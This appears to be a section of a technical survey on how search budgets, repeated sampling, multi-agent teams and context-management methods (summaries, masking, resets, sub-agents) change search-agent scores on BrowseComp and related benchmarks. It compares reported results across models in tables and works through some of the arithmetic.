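Sun and colleagues prompt the model to make up to 50 tool calls on a hard question, but it can do so only if its search budget allows. The budget can change a BrowseComp score more than the search engine does. In OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% with one turn of searching and 89.0% with up to 25, using the same search engine and tools.

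### Turns, tool calls, tokens and money

Testers set budgets in turns, tool calls, tokens or money. A turn is one round of the ReAct loop, and a tool call is a single request, such as one search. A budget in money covers the cost of tokens and the search provider's fees.

A limit on turns is not a limit on tool calls, because many models can request several searches in one turn. With a budget of 25 turns, a model that sends three queries per turn can make 75 searches, while a model that sends one can make 25. When *W&D* (2026) let models make several searches per turn on BrowseComp, the models needed significantly fewer turns to finish. OpenRouter's "max_tool_calls" setting, despite its name, caps the number of rounds of searching, according to Patel in *Live Web Search Benchmarks*. One of OpenRouter's one-turn runs made two searches, and its longest run on a table-filling task made 81, although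 no budget was above 25 turns.

Token limits depend on what the tester counts, because a model in a ReAct loop rereads its whole context at every step. If every turn adds $d$ tokens, the context holds $dT$ tokens after $T$ turns, but the model has read

$$d + 2d + \ldots + Td = \frac{d\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

At 5,000 tokens per turn, a run of 25 turns builds up a context of 125,000 tokens, and the model reads about 1.6 million tokens in total over those turns. A limit of 1 million tokens would stop this run after 19 turns if it counted everything the model reads, but the run would never reach the limit if it counted only the length of the context. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) instead sets one limit on tool calls and another on the tokens the model writes.

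Equal token counts can also cost different amounts, because prices vary by model and providers usually charge less for text that a model rereads. The stated limit may also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, one section of which had listed an unlimited budget as 1 million tokens.

### One, five and 25 turns

OpenRouter's August 2026 runs are the clearest public test of budgets, because they hold the model fixed and change only the search setup. They cover Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The search engines are Perplexity, Parallel, Exa and OpenAI's own. Each search returns excerpts from ten results, and the model can't open pages or run code. Reasoning effort is the same at every budget in this table, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The scores come from OpenRouter's November snapshot, and a dash marks a combination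 with no listed result.

| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.99 |
| Opus 5, Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% | $1.68 |
| Opus 5, Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Parallel | 43.7% | 60.2% | 77.9% | $1.07 |
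| GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | 41.8% | 59.0% | 77.8% | $0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Perplexity | – | – | 77.0% | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Exa | – | – | 67.4% | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Parallel | 23.7% | 42.5% | 56.0% | $0.07 |
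| GPT-5.6 Luna, Exa | 33.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% | $0.14 |

The ranking of the two strongest models reverses as the budget grows. With Perplexity, Sol leads Opus 5 by about 10 points at one turn, the two are level at five, and Opus 5 leads by about 7 at 25. The reversal comes later with Parallel and Exa. If scores between the tested budgets rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of turns, Opus 5 overtakes Sol at roughly 4 turns with Perplexity, 7 with Parallel and 14 with Exa. A tester with a ten-turn budget would therefore rank Opus 5 first with Perplexity and Parallel, but Sol first with Exa.

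Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead over Sol at 25 turns. OpenRouter gives a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3% for Opus 5 with Perplexity, and Sol's sample of 632 questions implies a range of about 79% to 85%. At one turn, Sol leads by 10 to 17 points with all three search engines.

Giving models the same number of search turns doesn't equalize their effort, and part of Sol's early lead may come from extra reasoning. With one turn of Perplexity search, Sol took about two minutes and cost $0.20 per question, while Opus 5 took 48 seconds and cost $0.14. Patel found that OpenAI's models often reason for longer when they can search less. Luna took 140 seconds with one turn and 111 seconds with 25.

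A model can also run out of turns before it answers. In one example from OpenRouter, a one-turn run on a question about the comic-book character Plastic Man ended after two searches without an answer and scored zero. If one model runs out of turns more often than another, the one-turn scores partly measure how well each model handles the cutoff.

Cost rises more slowly than the turn limit because a model can stop once it has an answer. With Perplexity, raising the limit from one turn to 25 multiplied the cost per question by about 7 for Opus 5 and 2.5 for Sol. The return on extra spending shrinks as the limit rises. For Opus 5, each additional correct answer cost about $1.20 between one and five turns, and about $2.10 between five and 25.

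Failed attempts account for much of the search cost. At 25 turns, Patel reports an average of 10.3 searches for correct BrowseComp answers and 19.7 for wrong ones. Hard questions lead to both long searches and errors, so the long searches don't necessarily cause the errors. Still, a customer with many unanswerable questions would pay for a lot of searching that finds no answer.

Models compare differently at equal cost than at equal numbers of turns. For about fifty cents, Opus 5 can take five turns and scores 66.5%, while Sol can take 25 turns and scores 82.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also beats Opus 5's five-turn score, reaching 77.0% with 25 turns for eight cents.

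### How much the engine matters at 25 turns

All four models scored highest with Perplexity. At 25 turns, the gap between a model's best and worst engine was 5 points for Sol, 7 for Opus 5, 10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 18 for Luna. Patel calculates that changing the engine moved scores by 10 points on average, while the average gap between the two expensive models and the two cheap ones was 15 points.

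Sol did no better with OpenAI's own search than with Exa, but that result covers only 99 questions, so its margin of error is about 8 points in either direction. Some of the other gaps are also close in size to the difference between two sets of results for the same configuration. Opus 5 with Parallel fell from 88.8% in August to 86.3% in the November snapshot, while its cost fell from $2.42 to $1.68. DeepSeek V4 Flash with Parallel rose from 64.6% to 69.1%.

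The excerpt-only design probably exaggerates the engine's importance. A model that can open pages may find the key sentence even when an engine's excerpts omit it, which would narrow the gap between engines. However, Opus 5's 89.0% with excerpts alone is close to the 90.8% that Anthropic reported with page reading, code and a budget of 10 million tokens. The two tests used different judges and numbers of questions, so we can't tell exactly how much the extra tools added.

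OpenRouter also ran Opus 5 with a single pre-set search. The model scored 12.0% with Exa and 11.0% with Perplexity, about a third of its one-turn scores. The scores were probably lower mainly because the model couldn't write its own query, but these runs also used medium reasoning effort instead of high, which may have contributed. Despite the lower effort, they cost $0.42 to $0.44 per question, three times as much as a one-turn run.

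OpenRouter has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to the models and search engines, and it earns more when customers search more. It also publishes results that point the other way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level exam questions, Sol scored about the same with 25 turns as with one, but 25 turns cost three times as much.

Another problem is that the configurations answered different numbers of questions. At 25 turns, the counts range from 99 to 1,241, and Opus 5 with Perplexity answered 573 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. If one configuration happened to answer easier questions, its score would be too high, and the margin of error would not fully reflect this when the selection isn't random.

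### Tables gain less from extra turns

On WideSearch, the table-filling benchmark, extra turns barely changed the main score for the two stronger models. These are OpenRouter's results with Perplexity, showing item F1 first and the share of perfect tables second.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% / 13.0% | 81.4% / 18.0% | 84.0% / 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.1% / 11.0% | 80.0% / 18.0% | 83.4% / 22.0% |
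| Opus 5 | 65.8% / 10.0% | 67.8% / 13.1% | 68.2% / 20.2% |

Opus 5 gained 2.4 points of item F1 while its cost rose from $0.23 to $2.14 per table. One turn may be enough to fill most cells because a model can send several searches per turn and may have memorized many of the facts.

Strict success rose much more than item F1, which rose only slightly. Opus 5 completed twice as many tables with 25 turns as with one, perhaps because it used the extra searches to fix the last few errors. With 100 to 200 tables per configuration, any single increase could be due to chance, but the share of perfect tables rose for every model and engine that OpenRouter tested at both budgets. Item F1 alone therefore understates the value of extra turns to anyone who needs complete tables.

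Sol leads Opus 5 on item F1 by 14 to 16 points at every budget, though the two complete nearly the same share of tables at 25 turns. Opus 5 may fail whole tables because of problems such as formatting, which would lower its average without affecting the tables it gets right.

### Several attempts at the same question

A tester can also use a larger budget for repeated sampling, in which the scaffold runs the same model on the same question several times. The runs differ because models choose their words partly at random. Scaffolds that restart a run when its context fills up also give the model extra attempts, even if they count as one in the published score.

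The simplest measure, pass@$k$, counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right. If question $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of success on each independent attempt, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three open models eight times each on 150 BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.7-Flash was right in 27% of single attempts, and at least one of its eight attempts was right on 59% of the questions (pass@8). If every question had been equally hard, pass@8 would have been 92%. The gap means that the questions vary a lot in difficulty, and that the model has almost no chance on many of them however often it tries.

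Pass@8, like the best-of-three WideSearch scores from Zhang and colleagues, requires the answer key to pick out the right attempt. A usable system has to choose without the key. One method is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Suppose three of eight runs correctly answer "WorkTime" and the other five name five different programs. Voting picks WorkTime, although a single run would have found it only three times in eight. If four runs had named the same wrong program, voting would have picked that instead.

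Best-of-$N$ returns the answer that scores highest on some measure of quality. Lee and colleagues used the model's stated confidence as that measure, and in a third method they weighted each vote by confidence. Their system, AggAgent, has the model search through the eight trajectories and write a final answer based on the evidence in them.

| BrowseComp, eight attempts | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-8 | AggAgent |
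|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% | 32.7% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

Confidence helps so much here because BrowseComp answers are easy to check. A run that has confirmed every clue has good reason to be confident, so it can outweigh several that guessed. On DeepSearchQA, where the answer is a list and stated confidence is less reliable, best-of-8 raised GLM-4.7-Flash only from 32% to 35%, while AggAgent reached 49%. Voting on complete answers doesn't work for lists or reports, since two runs rarely produce identical ones.

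Combining the same runs in different ways can change the score. *Argus* (2026) tested this with three search models and eight searches per question. Organizing the evidence into a graph before answering raised scores by 9 to 18 points compared with asking a language model to merge the results freely.

The one-attempt score estimates how often someone who asks once gets the right answer, and averaging it over eight runs makes the estimate steadier without raising it. A voting or best-of-8 score describes a product that does eight times the work. GLM-4.7-Flash with best-of-8 scores slightly higher than MiniMax-M2.5 with one attempt, but when both use the same method, MiniMax-M2.5 leads by 23 points with one attempt, 28 with majority voting and 15 with AggAgent.

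Pass@$k$ can also shrink a lead. Anthropic reports that on WebArena, which tests models on copies of real websites, Claude Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 2.7 points on the first attempt and by 1.0 point when a task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

Using AggAgent to choose an answer from eight runs adds only 5.7% to the cost of the runs, but those runs cost about eight times as much as one.

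### One agent or a team

In a multi-agent scaffold, several copies of the model work on one question and, unlike independent runs, can share what they find by exchanging messages or reporting to a lead agent. In Anthropic's multi-agent scaffold for Opus 4.6, the lead agent could only start subagents and read their reports, while the subagents did the searching.

The scores in this table are from Anthropic's system cards, with the Opus 4.8 scores as reported by R&D World (2026), a trade publication. The Opus 4.6 scores are slightly lower than first published because Anthropic found that some runs had used leaked answers.

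| Model | One agent | Team | Type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | Orchestrator and subagents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | Multi-agent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | Lead agent and subagents working in parallel |
| Claude Opus 5, pre-release | 90.5% | 93.6% | Ten agents with equal tools |

Using a team of agents adds 3 to 5 points, enough to change a ranking. Opus 4.8 with a team scores half a point more than Mythos 5 alone, but Mythos 5 leads by about 4 or 5 points when both work alone or both have teams.

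Token limits are hard to match between a single agent and a team. Opus 4.6 could use 10 million tokens when working alone. In a team, its orchestrator could use 1 million and each subagent had a context of 200,000, so the team would need 45 full subagents to reach the same total. With Opus 5, the single agent's limit was also 10 million, equal to the combined limit of ten agents with 1 million each. Actual use can still differ, because a single agent stops when it has an answer, while ten agents all start by reading the question and searching. Anthropic shows the cost rising with the number of agents, but its calculation assumes that every reread token gets the cheaper rate, so real bills could be higher.

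The clearest benefit of the extra spending is speed. By Anthropic's calculation, five copies of Opus 5 were 5.6 times as fast as one agent with a 10-million-token budget, and ten were only slightly faster, at 5.9 times. With Mythos 5, ten agents were 2.7 times as fast overall, and Anthropic traced most of the gain to hard questions. On the easier half of the difficulty scale, the typical question took slightly longer with a team because the agents had to coordinate.

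The design of the team also affects its speed and token use. Anthropic found that an orchestrator that waits for all its subagents to finish was slower and used more tokens than the best alternative at every level of accuracy. That orchestrator's subagents start fresh for each subtask, so they probably use extra tokens to rebuild the context.

These comparisons don't show whether teamwork itself improves the answers, because ten agents also get ten chances to find a good lead, much like ten independent runs. They lack a control in which a set of independent runs uses the same total number of tokens and a good method for choosing among the answers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) raises the related question of whether, for a single agent, more tokens help more in the current run or in a new one.

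### Whether a larger budget reveals skill or buys it

One view is that scores obtained with a small budget understate what a model can do. A BrowseComp question usually requires the solver to read one result before writing the next query, which a one-turn limit prevents. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a given test setup and its performance in a better one. On this view, the gap for Opus 5, which scored 35.8%, is more than 50 points.

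Not every model benefits from a larger budget, which supports this view. When Anthropic raised the limit on BrowseComp from 1 million tokens to 10 million, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. Some models seem to lack the skill to use a long search well. Opus 4.6 also scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens, so using more tokens can't explain its lead.

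The opposing view is that enough attempts can make up for a lack of skill. A model could find WorkTime by checking every time-tracking program against the clues, without knowing which to try first. Repeated sampling can have the same effect. A model with a 5% chance on each attempt has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@64 of 96%, although it is no better at any single search. In *Argus*, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the budget, up to 64 times the base compute, so a developer who can pay for that much compute has a large advantage over one who can't.

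Both views are partly right, and the better budget depends on what the score is for. Someone assessing the most a model could do for a determined user needs a large budget, and should check that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows. Opus 5 would rank above Sol in that assessment, but Sol would be the better choice for someone with fifty cents to spend on each question.

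## Managing a full context window

A search budget can be far larger than the context window, as with Claude Opus 5's budget of 10 million tokens on BrowseComp. To use such a budget, a scaffold needs context management, or rules for deleting, summarizing or splitting off older material as the context fills. Adding context management without changing the model has raised BrowseComp scores by as much as 20 points.

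### What goes wrong in a long search

Most of the text that accumulates in the context window comes from tools. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that search results and pages made up over 85% of the text in several Qwen models' contexts by the end of their BrowseComp-Plus runs. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's report on that model, at least about 20% of the search test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token window.

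*MEMENTO* (2026) points out that a larger window only postpones the problem, because models use long inputs poorly and can perform worse as the context grows. This decline, known as context rot, can end a search long before the window is full.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models in a plain ReAct loop, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns. They used BrowseComp-Plus, xbench-DeepSearch and 100 questions from BrowseComp. A judge read the last reasoning in each run and recorded whether the model gave up, answered but admitted doubts, answered confidently or ran out of room. The figures below are averages for BrowseComp over five repeats.

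| | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, with doubts | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |

The rows add up to 100% because no run filled its window or reached the turn limit. Qwen3.5 stopped after 22 tool calls on average. In 45% to 58% of runs, the model gave up or gave a wrong answer in which it had low confidence. Some of these runs were on questions that the same model usually got right in other attempts, so some of the searches stopped too soon.

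Hard questions lead to both long contexts and failures, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that length causes the failures. Xia and colleagues tried two remedies that help separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. First, they told the model to keep searching whenever it gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer, up to twice per run. The share of runs that ended in one of these ways barely changed, from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. Then they had the scaffold replace the context with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens. The share fell to 1.4% and 2.4%, respectively, and accuracy rose by 15 and 12 points. The old context evidently contributed to the failures, although the summary may also have helped by organizing the findings.

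The detailed prompt that raised Seed-OSS-36B's score on BrowseComp-Plus also includes a rule against giving up. The prompt may have worked better because the rule appeared before the model began to search, instead of after dozens of failed queries.

### The methods as algorithms

After $t$ turns, the context in a plain loop is

$$(q, r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ is the model's reasoning, $a$ is its tool calls and $o$ is what they returned. A scaffold with context management checks a trigger after each turn, usually the number of tokens. When the trigger is met, the scaffold builds a new context and the loop continues from there.

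| Method | New context |
|---|---|
| Summary | $q$ and a summary of the rest |
| Keep the last $N$ turns | $q$ and the last $N$ sets of $r$, $a$ and $o$ |
| Mask old results | $q$, every $r$ and $a$, but only the last $N$ results |
| Discard everything | $q$ |

Summarizing takes an extra call to a language model, and the summary may leave out a fact that matters later. The other three methods follow a fixed rule and need no extra call. Masking replaces each old result with a short placeholder but keeps the model's searches and conclusions in the context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also tested a milder form of discarding, which drops the oldest 75% of the tool-call history.

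Sub-agents prevent much of the build-up because the main agent's context receives only their summaries, not the pages they read. Xia and colleagues used the design by Sun and colleagues, in which the main agent decides when to start a sub-agent.

GLM-5's developers combined two of these methods. Their scaffold masks every result from before the last five turns. If the context still grows past 32,000 tokens, the scaffold deletes the whole history, restarts from the question and keeps masking. GLM-5 scored 55.3% on BrowseComp with neither method, 62.0% with masking alone and 75.9% with both.

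A run in Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, shows how much can depend on the choice. The question asked for a viral song by an American rapper who was born in October in the 1990s and joined a gang at 14. The featured artist's father had spent 15 years in prison. DeepSeek-V3.2 spent most of its first 23 turns on the wrong rapper, Lil Durk. Its latest search had just turned up the right one, Stupid Young, when the context reached the threshold. Feng and colleagues continued the run in three ways, for three turns each:

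- With everything discarded, the model started again with broad searches and soon came back to Lil Durk.
- With a summary, it went on investigating Lil Durk, because most of the history was about him.
- With only the last few turns, it confirmed Stupid Young's birthday and found the song, "Mando".

In another run, a full reset worked better than keeping the last turns. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had found the right document but couldn't open the PDF. With the recent turns still in its context, it tried the same PDF again. After a full reset, it repeated some of its earlier work, then fetched the text through another address and found the answer, live crickets.

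### Different procedures called "discard-all"

Papers use the name "discard-all" for several procedures. Feng and colleagues keep only the question. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), on a medical search agent, also keeps a minimal task description and tells the model to restart within its remaining tool budget. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes deleting the tool-call history, but it is unclear whether that includes the reasoning between calls. Xia and colleagues delete every tool result except the latest, so the model's reasoning apparently stays. Their version would have preserved the clue about Stupid Young, because it came from the latest search.

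The trigger for managing the context also varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* sets it at 80% of a 128,000-token window, or about 102,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues reset GPT-OSS-120B at about 26,000 tokens and their other two models at about 51,000. Xia and colleagues use 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus. The term "folding" also has several meanings. In *MEMENTO* it means keeping saved notes plus the turns since the latest note. Sun and colleagues use it for sub-agents, and GLM-5's developers use it for masking.

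The reported gains are hard to compare. Discarding context added 16 points to DeepSeek-V3.2's BrowseComp score and 11 to QuarkMedSearch's. *LoHoSearch* (2026), which introduces a harder search benchmark, reset DeepSeek-V4-Flash's context when the window was 80% full and added a step that checks whether an answer meets every condition. Together, these changes raised the model's score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the new benchmark, from 10.0% to 16.8%. *LoHoSearch* calls the second gain marginal, although the model answered about two-thirds more questions correctly.

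### The chance of finishing and the chance of being right

Feng and colleagues split a success rate into two parts. Let $S$ be the event that a run reaches a final answer before its turns or its context run out, and $C$ the event that this answer is correct. A run succeeds only if both happen, so by the definition of conditional probability

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) = \eta\rho.$$

Here $\eta$ is search efficiency and $\rho$ is terminal precision. If a model finishes 80 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, then $\eta = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and the success rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. This equation is always true, so it can show which part changed but can't explain why a method works.

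A full reset gives the model a new attempt with no memory of the last one. Suppose each attempt at a question finishes with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the budget allows $N$ attempts. The chance that all of them fail to finish is $(1-\eta)^N$, so the chance that at least one finishes is

$$1 - (1-\eta)^N.$$

This has the same form as pass@$k$, but with the chance that an attempt finishes in place of the chance that it is correct. The scaffold takes the first answer it gets, so unlike pass@$k$, it doesn't need the answer key to choose one.

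Here is an example with invented numbers. In one long context, a model finishes 95% of the time but is right in only 45% of those cases, so it succeeds 43% of the time. With resets at a much shorter length, each attempt finishes only 40% of the time, but finished answers are right 65% of the time, so one attempt succeeds 26% of the time. With four attempts, the probability that at least one finishes is $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$, and the success rate rises to $0.87 \times 0.65 = 0.57$.

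That result assumes every question is equally hard. If each attempt instead has a 70% chance of finishing on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the average is still 40%.

| | Finishes in one attempt | Finishes in four attempts | Success in four, $\rho = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions alike | 40% | 87% | 57% |
| Easier half | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Harder half | 10% | 34% | 22% |
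| Average of the two halves | 40% | 67% | 43% |

The gain over a single attempt falls from 31 points to 17, and the resets now do no better than the long context. Easier questions don't need most of the extra attempts, and four attempts are too few for the harder ones. The formula $1-(1-\eta)^N$ is concave in $\eta$, so its average over the questions is lower than its value at the average $\eta$. Feng and colleagues state it for a single question, where this problem doesn't arise, but anyone who puts a benchmark's average finishing rate into it will overestimate the benefit of resets.

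The real gain could be even smaller. Resets let the model finish more hard questions, and its answers to those are probably wrong more often, so $\rho$ would fall. The attempts also share one turn budget, which may cut the last attempt short. The formula doesn't apply to summaries or to keeping the last few turns, because the model's earlier mistakes then carry over.

### Three models under five setups

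Feng and colleagues tested three open models on 200 BrowseComp questions. Each model had a 128,000-token window and, when the scaffold managed the context, up to 400 turns. Alibaba, where most of the team works, trained the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi-DeepResearch for this kind of search.

| | No management | Discard all | Keep last 5 turns | Summary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
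| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

The adaptive method is AgentSwing. When the context reaches the threshold, the scaffold applies the other three methods side by side and lets each version run for three more turns. The model then reads the three continuations, picks the most promising one and drops the rest. In the "Mando" run, the model picked the version that kept the last few turns.

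Every method helped every model, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 14.5 points from discarding everything and only 5 from summaries. Without context management, it trailed Tongyi-DeepResearch by 4.5 points. With discard-all the two were level, and with the adaptive method DeepSeek-V3.2 led by 2 points, though with 200 questions, gaps this small could be chance. The summary scores also partly depend on GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the summaries for all three models.

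The benefit of the adaptive method seems to come from looking ahead. GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.0% when the scaffold picked one of the three versions at random, and 50.0% when the model chose without seeing any continuation. One turn of lookahead gave 52.5%, three gave 60.0% and five gave 55.0%. If Feng and colleagues chose three turns after seeing these scores, 60.0% probably slightly overstates how well the method works. The discarded branches also use tokens, although Feng and colleagues found the overhead modest.

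Some questions were long enough to trigger context management under every method. On these, the fixed methods reached similar success rates by different routes.

| | Questions | Finished | Right | $\eta$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, discard all | 73 | 40 | 24 | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, keep last 5 | 73 | 53 | 23 | 72.6% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, summary | 73 | 72 | 22 | 98.6% | 30.6% |
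| Tongyi-DeepResearch, discard all | 45 | 11 | 9 | 24.4% | 81.8% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, keep last 5 | 45 | 42 | 9 | 93.3% | 21.4% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, summary | 45 | 35 | 9 | 77.8% | 25.7% |

Tongyi-DeepResearch got nine questions right with each fixed method. Its high precision with discard-all comes entirely from giving fewer wrong answers. Someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one should prefer discard-all, although BrowseComp's accuracy score counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one.

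Comparing precision fairly therefore requires a set of questions that the model finishes under every setting. Feng and colleagues used such a set to test discard-all and found that precision fell as they let the context grow longer before each reset. Because the questions were the same, this is more direct evidence of context rot.

The benefit of context management also depends on the turn limit. With small limits, it helped little, and some of the fixed methods did worse than no context management. After its context is reset, a model needs turns to recover its progress, and it can run out of turns before it does.

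### The best method depends on the model

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods, each with a limit of 100 turns. Three of them write summaries. One does so at 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp, another every ten turns, and the third when the model seems stuck in at least half of its last ten turns. "Keep last 3" deletes older tool results but not the model's reasoning. The last three columns are for Qwen3.5-397B.

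| BrowseComp | GLM-4.7 accuracy | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Tool calls | Gave up or wrong with doubts | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 33.8% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Summary, by length | 49.0% | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Summary, every ten turns | 44.0% | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| Summary, when stuck | 46.8% | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% |
| Discard all results but the last | 46.0% | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
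| Keep last 3 | 42.0% | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Keep last 3, plus summary | 44.6% | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Sub-agents | 44.0% | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5, scoring almost six points higher than any other, but one of the weaker methods for GLM-4.7. The two models scored nearly the same in a plain loop, but Qwen3.5 led by ten points with sub-agents and trailed by two with summaries triggered by length. A tester who used one of these last two methods for both models would therefore rank them differently depending on which one they chose.

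Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models with strong agentic skills. GLM-5, the strongest model they tested, also did better with sub-agents than with the one other method they tried on it. But in a plain loop, Qwen3.5 averaged only about three points more than GLM-4.7 across the three benchmarks, which is little evidence for calling one strong and the other weak. Differences in training could explain the pattern equally well. Sun and colleagues' model scored 15 points higher after training with sub-agent tools, and Qwen3.5 may have had more of that training than GLM-4.7.

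The last two columns show what happened to the runs that used to end early. With summaries, Qwen3.5 rarely gave up, but more than a third of its runs used all 100 turns without an answer. A longer limit might have turned some of these into correct answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports an average of 364 steps with its summary method, which scored 60.2%, compared with 67.6% for discarding everything in the same tests.

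### GLM-5 at 60.0% and at 75.9%

Xia and colleagues report that GLM-5 scores 44.6% in a plain loop, 54.2% when the scaffold keeps the last three turns and adds summaries, and 60.0% with sub-agents. The model's developers report a best score of 75.9%. Both teams used questions from the same benchmark, but most other test conditions differed.

| | Xia and colleagues | GLM-5's developers |
|---|---|---|
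| Questions | 100 from BrowseComp | BrowseComp, with no mention of a sample |
| Neither masking nor resets | 44.6% | 55.3% |
| Best method | Sub-agents | Masking plus full resets |
| Turn limit | 100 | Several budgets; 75.9% is the final score |
| Tools | Search, and a page reader in which a small model extracts the relevant text | Search, open, find and Python |
| Judge | Apparently GPT-OSS-120B | o3-mini with OpenAI's prompt |

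About 11 of the 16 points between the two best scores existed before either team used context management. Context management added 15 points in one test and 21 in the other. This split is approximate because a better page reader or a longer turn limit could also make context management more effective.

The developers' tables make the gain look smaller. They list GLM-5 at 62.0% "without" context management, but according to a note, this run already kept only the last five turns in detail. The developers also describe the method behind their context-managed score as the combination in one place and as plain discard-all in another.

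### Stronger models often need less help

Zhang and colleagues used masking to measure when old results are still useful. They kept the last five results and let the model reopen any earlier page. Then they varied the model and the retriever on BrowseComp-Plus and kept the rest of the scaffold fixed. AgentIR is a retriever trained for search agents.

| Model and retriever | Without masking | With masking | Change |
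|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, BM25 | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 46.1% | 55.7% | +9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, AgentIR | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |

Masking helps most when the starting score is in the middle of the range. With a weak retriever, the context often contains too little evidence for masking to help. A strong model with a good retriever can already ignore most of the clutter, so masking mainly removes evidence it would have used. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an exception, since it gained almost four points from a high starting score. Size alone doesn't determine the gain, since Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same architecture and number of parameters but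 gained 11.7 and 3.7 points.

GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing here, though it gained 8.5 to 20.5 points in Feng and colleagues' tests. Its starting score was far higher this time, helped by a small, fixed document collection and a better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that a weak scaffold makes context management look more useful than it is, because almost any way of removing clutter helps a run that is already going badly. Masking can also lower scores, as it did on GAIA, where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. That is a loss of five questions if the set had 103, which would fit the reported scores.

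### Managers that learn what to keep

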